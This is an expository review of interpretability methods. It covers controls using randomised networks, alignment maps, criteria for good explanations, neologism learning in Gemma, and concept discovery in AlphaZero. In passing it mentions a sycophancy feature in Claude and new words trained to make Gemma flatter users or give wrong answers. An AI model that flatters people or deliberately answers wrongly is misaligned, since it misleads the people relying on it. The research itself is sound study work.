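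### Plausible results from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. If 5% of regions pass the threshold by chance, testing 10,000 gives about 500 false discoveries.

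*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. Some patterns in its activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted whether reviews were positive with some success. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, so researchers also need to compare probe results with those from an untrained network.

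SAEs can also fail this comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the latent had fired on marked tokens in other passages. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that used fresh random noise as each token's input vector, so that repeated words had different vectors.

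This is probably because many latents in the random networks fired on only one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues found this difference by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over the vocabulary, but the description scores didn't reflect it. A latent that is easy to describe can therefore score highly even if the network didn't learn it.

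The right control depends on the claim. Randomising every weight except the input and output word vectors tests whether those vectors alone produce the result. Randomising one block of layers tests whether those layers matter, and repeating the analysis on a partly trained model tests whether the result appears only once the network has the ability being explained. An explanation that does no better on the real network than on such controls can be discarded, but two incompatible explanations may both do better on the real network.

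### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, partly because of how networks process activations. A network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries, so it can immediately read a variable stored along a direction. Reading a variable stored in a more complicated form takes further computation.

The experiments on Pythia give some support to the restriction to linear maps. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task about names, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy, while the largest nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) add in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a causal variable represented nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

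That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the reviewed searches were restricted to linear maps from the start. Small recurrent networks provide a counterexample. When researchers trained them to repeat sequences of symbols, the networks encoded each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. These representations are nested like the layers of an onion, so a search limited to rotations would not separate them.

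Restricting the map blocks the lookup table in the proof, but it leaves more ordinary kinds of ambiguity, so it doesn't guarantee a single answer either. The 159 placements for exclusive-or used plain groups of neurons, without even a rotation. Linear maps can also compute part of the task themselves, since on Pythia they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

### Predicting new cases

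Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's old argument that, by a loose enough standard, any ordinary physical object implements any program. They even see something positive in the theorem, because researchers can still use a contrived map to predict which internal changes will produce which answers. For a fixed, fully specified behaviour, they find it hard to see what more an explanation should provide.

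Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the two answers, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails may have had a representation of "same expression" but not of "same".

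An arbitrary lookup table gives no guidance on a new input, but a map that follows the network's own representation is more likely to, because the network will put the new input into the same form. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which Jing Huang and others located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, a variant of a price comparison might give the price in Turkish lira.

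An additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues provides a direct test of this reply. In their main experiment on names, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. They then repeated it on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely new names in the test:

| Network | Names shared between training and test | New names in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Near-perfect with a nonlinear map | No successful alignment |
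| Trained | Near-perfect with a nonlinear map | Perfect with a nonlinear map, fairly high with a linear one |

Here, requiring an explanation to predict new cases separates a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't, which a high score alone could not do. The requirement doesn't show that the variable is linear, since the nonlinear map passed too. It also can't distinguish between two algorithms that make the same predictions about new names. In principle, the theorem covers every possible input, so some contrived map would predict all new cases correctly, but nobody is likely to find that map from a limited sample.

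### Criteria for a good explanation

Restricting the map and testing predictions help researchers choose an explanation, but they also have to decide what they want from one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that a network which generalises has learned some structure in its data. They regard its internal computation as an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation", and they see the researcher's task as extracting it.

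This leads them to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also get the steps right:

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Here sᵢ is the intermediate state the explanation predicts and xᵢ is the network's activation, for inputs from a stated range. Both formulas for exclusive or are behaviourally faithful, but the one that begins with "A or B" is explanatorily faithful only if that value appears at the right stage of the computation.

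The distinction is important, but the theorem still applies to the definition. A truth value can match a list of activations only under some alignment map, so the definition is only as strict as the limits on that map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique ur-explanation. The thousands of explanations that pass the tests for one tiny network show that current tests may be unable to identify it, but they don't refute the claim, since an explanation can pass a test without being true.

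For an explanation to count as mechanistic, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions:

- It is about the model itself, not the larger system that samples its words and gives it tools.
- It refers to things that are really in the network, not just to convenient fictions.
- It follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

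Much current work does not meet the demand for a continuous chain. Attribution graphs, for instance, have error nodes and take attention patterns as given. Falsifiability is easier to achieve, and requiring it rules out many vague explanations, such as "the model uses its knowledge of arithmetic", which predicts almost nothing. The explanation "one path estimates the size and another finds the last digit" can be tested, because it implies that changing the second path will alter the last digit but not the rough size.

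A faithful explanation can have limited coverage. It may be exactly right for a tenth of the inputs but not address the rest, or it may describe only one of several parallel paths. Both gaps are acceptable if the researcher reports them. They become misleading when the researcher presents a finding about simple template sentences as an account of how the model handles language in general.

An explanation should also be proportional, which means it includes the details that make a difference and no others. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because the triangle was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a green one.

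For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "the model represents Texas" is at about the right level of abstraction. The name of the city is too specific, because Houston should lead to the same answer, and "a place in the United States" is too general, because Oakland leads to a different one. Researchers can test this by changing details the explanation leaves out, which should not affect the answer, and then replacing the representation of Texas with that of another state, which should change it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the city does matter a little, because the model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Whether the explanation should include this connection depends on how small an effect it needs to account for.

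### Counting the bits

One candidate measure of an explanation's simplicity is description length, the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the explanation so that a receiver could reconstruct the data from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a close connection between understanding something and compressing it, but they point out that a zip file doesn't make its contents easier to understand.

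Take two SAEs that reconstruct the same activations equally well. One has 16,384 features, of which 20 are active at a time, and the other has a million, of which 10 are active. Naming k active features out of n takes

log₂ C(n, k) bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This comes to about 219 bits for the smaller dictionary and 178 for the larger one. By this measure the larger dictionary gives the simpler description, but the receiver also needs to know how strongly each feature is active and what direction it stands for. Suppose each strength takes 8 bits, and each direction consists of 4,096 numbers that take 8 bits each:

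| | 16,384 features, 20 active | 1,000,000 features, 10 active |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active features | 219 bits | 178 bits |
| Their strengths | 160 bits | 80 bits |
| Total for each activation | 379 bits | 258 bits |
| The dictionary, sent once | 537 million bits | 32.8 billion bits |

The larger dictionary saves about 121 bits per activation, so it takes more than 260 million activations to offset the extra bits needed to describe the dictionary. If its reconstructions were also more accurate, fewer activations would be enough, because the sender would need fewer bits to correct the errors. In the extreme case of one feature per activation, the dictionary would be as long as the data.

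The same accounting applies to alignment maps:

total length = algorithm + map + corrections for wrong predictions

A map onto a single direction takes 4,096 numbers. The lookup table in the theorem needs an entry for every combination of inputs, so it is no shorter than a list of the answers. On this view, a nonlinear map is acceptable if it saves more bits by removing errors than it takes to describe. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because the result depends on how many bits encode each number and how much data the map is applied to.

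Small differences in length shouldn't count for much either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and in their experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort, since someone reading descriptions from the larger dictionary has a million labels to check.

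### Is there a right level?

Researchers still disagree about whether a network has a correct level of description to discover or whether the task determines the level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is something real to discover, but also that the best explanation depends on who needs it. A rough account can be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing its safety requires a precise one. Researchers also choose how to measure precision, and they bring assumptions to their tools, such as the assumption behind SAEs that features are sparse and linear.

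*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an explanation by its task, as a simplified substitute for the network that answers chosen questions about it. Researchers should state what the questions are and how much each one matters, what form the explanation may take, and how they will measure its errors. For the Dallas example, the question might be which capital the model will name after a change to the state variable. The form might be a circuit of at most ten groups, and the error might be the share of wrong predictions. Researchers should also report an estimate of the result's uncertainty, as they would for any other statistical finding.

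In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a practical case for this priority. They announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and recommended starting with a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a proxy task, and trying simple methods before elaborate ones. The team had earlier found that an ordinary probe detected harmful intent better than SAE latents did, which also supported trying simple methods first.

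Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a full understanding of networks was still worth pursuing, partly because people who know why something goes wrong are better able to fix it. He also saw progress towards circuits that are both simple and faithful, including some in small models trained with most of their weights set to zero.

The pragmatic approach has a clear advantage in feedback, because researchers can check whether a method beats a simpler one on a stand-in task. But a stand-in task covers only situations that researchers know how to stage. If the concern is that a model will behave differently in untested circumstances, success on the task is reassuring only if the same mechanism will operate in those circumstances too. Usefulness then depends on explanatory faithfulness, so the two sides want much the same evidence.

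Méloux and colleagues mention a case in which researchers may never have to choose. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same results. Two explanations of a network might be like this if they agreed on every possible intervention. Most competing explanations are not, because researchers have compared them on only a few interventions, and their predictions could still differ on others.

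The task can determine which question to answer and how much error is acceptable, but not what the answer is, and there may be no answer that is both correct and simple enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the contrary assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They present it as a conjecture on which the whole project depends.

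### A checklist for judging an explanation

The steps below run roughly from easy checks that can settle the choice early to comparisons that only make sense for explanations that have passed those checks.

1. State the question, the range of inputs and the amount of error that would be acceptable for the purpose.
2. Name the units and the alignment map. Record how flexible the map is and how many examples went into training it.
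3. Before testing, write down a result that would show the explanation to be wrong.
4. Run the whole procedure on a suitable randomised network. If the result is about as good, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.
5. Write down at least one serious rival, and intervene on cases where the two make different predictions.
6. Repeat the test on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find the explanation, such as new names, formats or wording.
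7. Change the details that the explanation ignores, then the values that it names. Only the second kind of change should matter.
8. Report the share of inputs and of the behaviour that the explanation covers, including any unexplained remainder.
9. Compare the surviving explanations by total length, counting the map and the dictionary. If they are close, keep both and look for an intervention that would separate them.
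10. Check whether the explanation serves its purpose better than a simpler method, such as a linear probe or a direct question to the model.

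## Recovering the model's own concepts

A researcher who shows that a network represents Texas has matched an internal state to a concept people already had. Even if the match passes every test on the checklist, the researcher chose the concept, and the network may group things in ways nobody thought to look for. A model's conceptual vocabulary is the set of distinctions it represents and uses in its computation, whether or not people have words for them. Recovering that vocabulary is harder than explaining one behaviour and needs its own standard of success.

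### Four demands

Someone who claims to have recovered a model's vocabulary should be able to show four things:

1. The model itself draws the distinctions. Othello-GPT, for example, distinguished "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white.
2. The model uses them, so changing one of them changes what the model does.
3. Together they account for most of the model's behaviour, not just a few well-studied cases.
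4. Researchers know how the model combines them into larger meanings.

A list of labelled features meets at most part of this standard. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses the list Anthropic made in 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with 34 million latents. One latent, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model is sycophantic. But a person can flatter someone without having a concept of flattery, so the latent may track how the model behaves rather than a distinction it draws. The evidence is better for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, because amplifying it made Claude talk obsessively about the bridge. But researchers would have to repeat such a test for every latent, and the list has gaps. Slightly under half of the latents seemed interpretable, and only just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own latent.

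Even a complete list of features would leave out how they combine. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France, the active features might be "Greg", "Maria", "Italy", "France" and "lives in". The same features would be active if the text swapped the two countries. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who found that a model marks which items belong together by giving them similar values in a separate part of activation space. Suppose each item has two values there, with (1, 0) for "Greg", (0.9, 0.1) for "Italy" and (0.1, 0.9) for "France". The dot product of "Greg" with "Italy" is 0.9 and with "France" only 0.1, so a probe can recover the fact that Greg lives in Italy. This work identifies one rule for combining features, for simple facts in a small artificial world.

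### The case for new words

Better labels won't be enough if no existing word fits the model's concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on close inspection. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept, whereas a new name, such as "sentiment_M" (M for machine), reminds them that they still have to find out what it responds to.

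They also think that words settle at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and "thing" conveys very little. Words can also be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so people don't have to describe a house from scratch each time.

The obvious objection to coining new words is that people can describe a new concept in existing ones, if at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible but consider such descriptions too cumbersome. This weakens the "can't" in their title, because the case for new words then rests on convenience. They also acknowledge that a name only lets people refer to a concept, and that people may not yet understand the concept it names. They assume that machine concepts differ from human ones, so the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

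### Teaching a model a new word

Neologism learning puts the proposal into practice by adding a word to a model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model. Every token has an input vector, or embedding. The researchers create a token w, copy its starting vector e from an unrelated word, and use it in prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a w answer." Each prompt x comes with a response y⁺ that shows the intended concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new vector:

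minimise over e: average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, both relative to y⁻ and in absolute terms. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without w.

In an early experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Google's open model Gemma a new word for varied answers. When they asked the ordinary model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% for ten truly random guesses. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

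In another experiment, researchers tried to capture Gemma's own concept of a good answer in a new word. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, it refused. Training hadn't paired the word with "not", so these results show that Gemma could combine it with ordinary English to some extent.

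Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma 3 4B, then asked the model what the words meant. To test its explanations, they put each one into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each version closed. A stronger model wrote the longer descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

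| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Gemma surprised the researchers by suggesting "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has this effect on models but seems unrelated to people. They relied on their own sense of English to judge that it seems unrelated. A person might also give a short answer to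 such an odd request, and it would help to know how other random nouns affect the models' answers.

Some of the synonyms seem to come from the starting vector rather than from training. For the word that made Gemma overuse "like", Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and the researchers had copied that word's starting vector from "single". For the word that made it give short answers, Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and the starting vector came from "accurate". Repeating the training from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would help separate the effect of training from that of the starting vector.

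The longer descriptions have a different weakness. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the stronger model summarised Gemma's frequent use of "like" in its answers, not anything Gemma had written about the word's meaning.

They also taught Gemma three new words together, one each for answers that are short, answers that contain numbers, and answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The last is close to a real machine concept, since people have no word for it. When they asked for that concept alone, the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. When they asked for all three concepts together, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39. But examples worked better for short answers alone, so new words seem to help most with concepts that are hard to learn from a few examples.

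Other researchers have extended the method. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that new words steered a model better than LoRA finetuning with the same data and settings. When asked about a new word, the model occasionally made up other words. In the original method, the model can take a new word as input but never output it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains an output vector for the word, and uses a wider range of questions about its meaning.

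These experiments show that a model can take up a concept from examples and sometimes describe it. They don't show that the model used the concept before anyone taught it the word, because the researchers chose the examples that define the concept. To find concepts that a model developed by itself, researchers have to start from its internal states.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

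Chess is a good place to look for a model's own concepts, because people have studied it for centuries and machines play it much better. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess through self-play, without human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

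They represent a concept as a vector v in one layer's activations that helps to explain why AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a worse one. They then solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small sets most entries to zero. (As written, v = 0 would satisfy every condition, so a working version needs a margin.) The preferred line therefore has to contain more of the concept at every step. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Comparing the preferred line with several worse ones leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident.

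The search focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than grandmasters' games. It used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The search produced many candidates, to which the researchers applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For each concept, they collected other positions in which v satisfied the same conditions. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They report that students trained this way improved far more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

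The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild v from the main directions that the network's activations take on human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A positive novelty score shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but this doesn't necessarily mean that grandmasters don't know it.

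Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles without names or explanations, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
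|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which let White later sacrifice the queen for long-term gain. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but using it to prepare this sacrifice was unfamiliar. A grandmaster called a related plan "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

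All four players improved, and the total number of puzzles solved rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. At that minimum, the gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero. A cruder test counts only the direction of change. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

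More seriously, the study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after seeing lines for unrelated positions. The players may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, counterintuitive moves, and looked for such moves in the second set. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They controlled for it with the AI students by training some on random positions, and the same control for the players would have been very informative. They reasonably call the study a proof of concept. It makes it plausible that experts can learn something from a machine's internal concepts, but it can't show how much the players learned or how many people could do the same.

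It also doesn't show whether AlphaZero's choices depend on these vectors, since a vector could pick out useful training positions without causing the moves. A more direct test would be to change a vector inside AlphaZero and see whether its plan changes.

### From concepts to propositions

Even a complete set of concepts wouldn't show what a model takes to be true or what it is trying to do. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. He therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "a war has started". An attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. A model that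 believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A full log would be endless, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time or that matter most.

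Current methods provide parts of such a log. Probes can decode some propositions, but they mainly reveal states that resemble beliefs. SAEs mostly find concepts, and the J-lens is limited to single tokens. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, but the even-number experiment didn't settle whether the state it changed was a belief about rewards. An accurate list of concepts wouldn't answer that question, because it is about attitudes.

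Chalmers answers the objection that AI systems have no minds, and therefore no beliefs, by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. The definition avoids the dispute about minds but makes attitudes easy to attribute, so each claim about one needs a test. Chalmers suggests that a state is a belief partly because of how it combines with desires to produce action. Suppose a researcher patches in a state that seems to encode that it will rain. If it works like a belief, the model should advise a walker to take an umbrella and a gardener not to bother watering. If it is only a supposition, it should affect answers to "what if" questions but not this advice.

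*AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many theories allow language agents, which are built around a language model and keep records in ordinary language, to have beliefs and desires. It grants that psychofunctionalists may disagree, because they define these states by their roles in an empirical theory of human cognition. Chalmers considers such a definition too centred on humans. Interpretability has a further complication, because a network's activations, unlike an agent's written records, aren't in English.

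The hardest objection to thought logging is that the content of a state may depend on things outside the system. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a person on a distant planet is just like someone on Earth, but the clear liquid there isn't H₂O, so the two people's thoughts about "water" concern different substances. If that is right, activations alone don't determine what a model's states are about. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option seems good enough for predicting behaviour. But Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent real-world entities at all or only the patterns in which words occur, and a log written in ordinary sentences could easily hide the difference.

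### Do different models share concepts?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the view that models will come to share concepts with each other and with people as they improve, which might make new words unnecessary. They accept that the overlap grew while machines were approaching human ability, but expect it to shrink once machines exceed that ability.

The results from chess support parts of both views. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero couldn't have copied these from people, so the game must favour some of the same distinctions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such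 as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the fall as a drift towards alien representations. It may also mean that the deeper layers discard information no longer needed to choose a move, or store it in a form that is harder to decode.

The transfer of "lack" from Gemma to Gemini is suggestive, but Google developed both models, so they may share training data or methods. A broader 2026 result is that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Since the two kinds of model learn from different kinds of data, this is better evidence that the arrangement of concepts reflects the world rather than one body of text. Captions and other human labels could still have given the vision models some of the same structure.

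Finding the same distinction in two models would make it less likely to be an accident of one training run, and might let researchers reuse a dictionary or a probe. It wouldn't show that both models use the distinction in the same way. Two models could also agree on most of their variance and still differ in the part that matters for a given question. Claude's J-space, for example, is a small part of its activations but has a large effect on its reasoning. And the models may share a concept that people don't have.

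### Distinctions that people may be unable to use

Some of a model's distinctions may be impossible to express in a form people can use. Pafla and colleagues argue that people understand a system through what they can do with it, and compare two ways of deciding which chest-pain patients to fast-track. The first is a score that adds 1 point for an abnormal ECG, 1 for a raised troponin level (a sign of heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, subtracts 1 for a clear non-cardiac cause, and fast-tracks anyone with at least 2 points. A nurse can see that a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG has 1.5 points, and that a raised troponin level would change the decision. The second is a chatbot that gives fluent reasons, but staff can't tell from them how a change in one finding would affect the decision.

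By this standard, an accurate description of a machine concept can still be useless. If a distinction depends on thousands of small factors, a complete description will be too long to apply and a short one will make wrong predictions. Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe their chess concepts without oversimplifying, and they admit that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common.

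Yet the grandmaster who studied that concept did better on new puzzles after seeing only examples. If the improvement was real, people can learn a concept they can't define, much as they learn to recognise a composer's style. Where even examples fail, researchers can give the state a neutral name, detect it with a probe and measure what happens when they change it, which gives them some control over it without much understanding.

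We don't know how often examples would fail to teach a concept. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn, and then taught them to some of the best players in the world.
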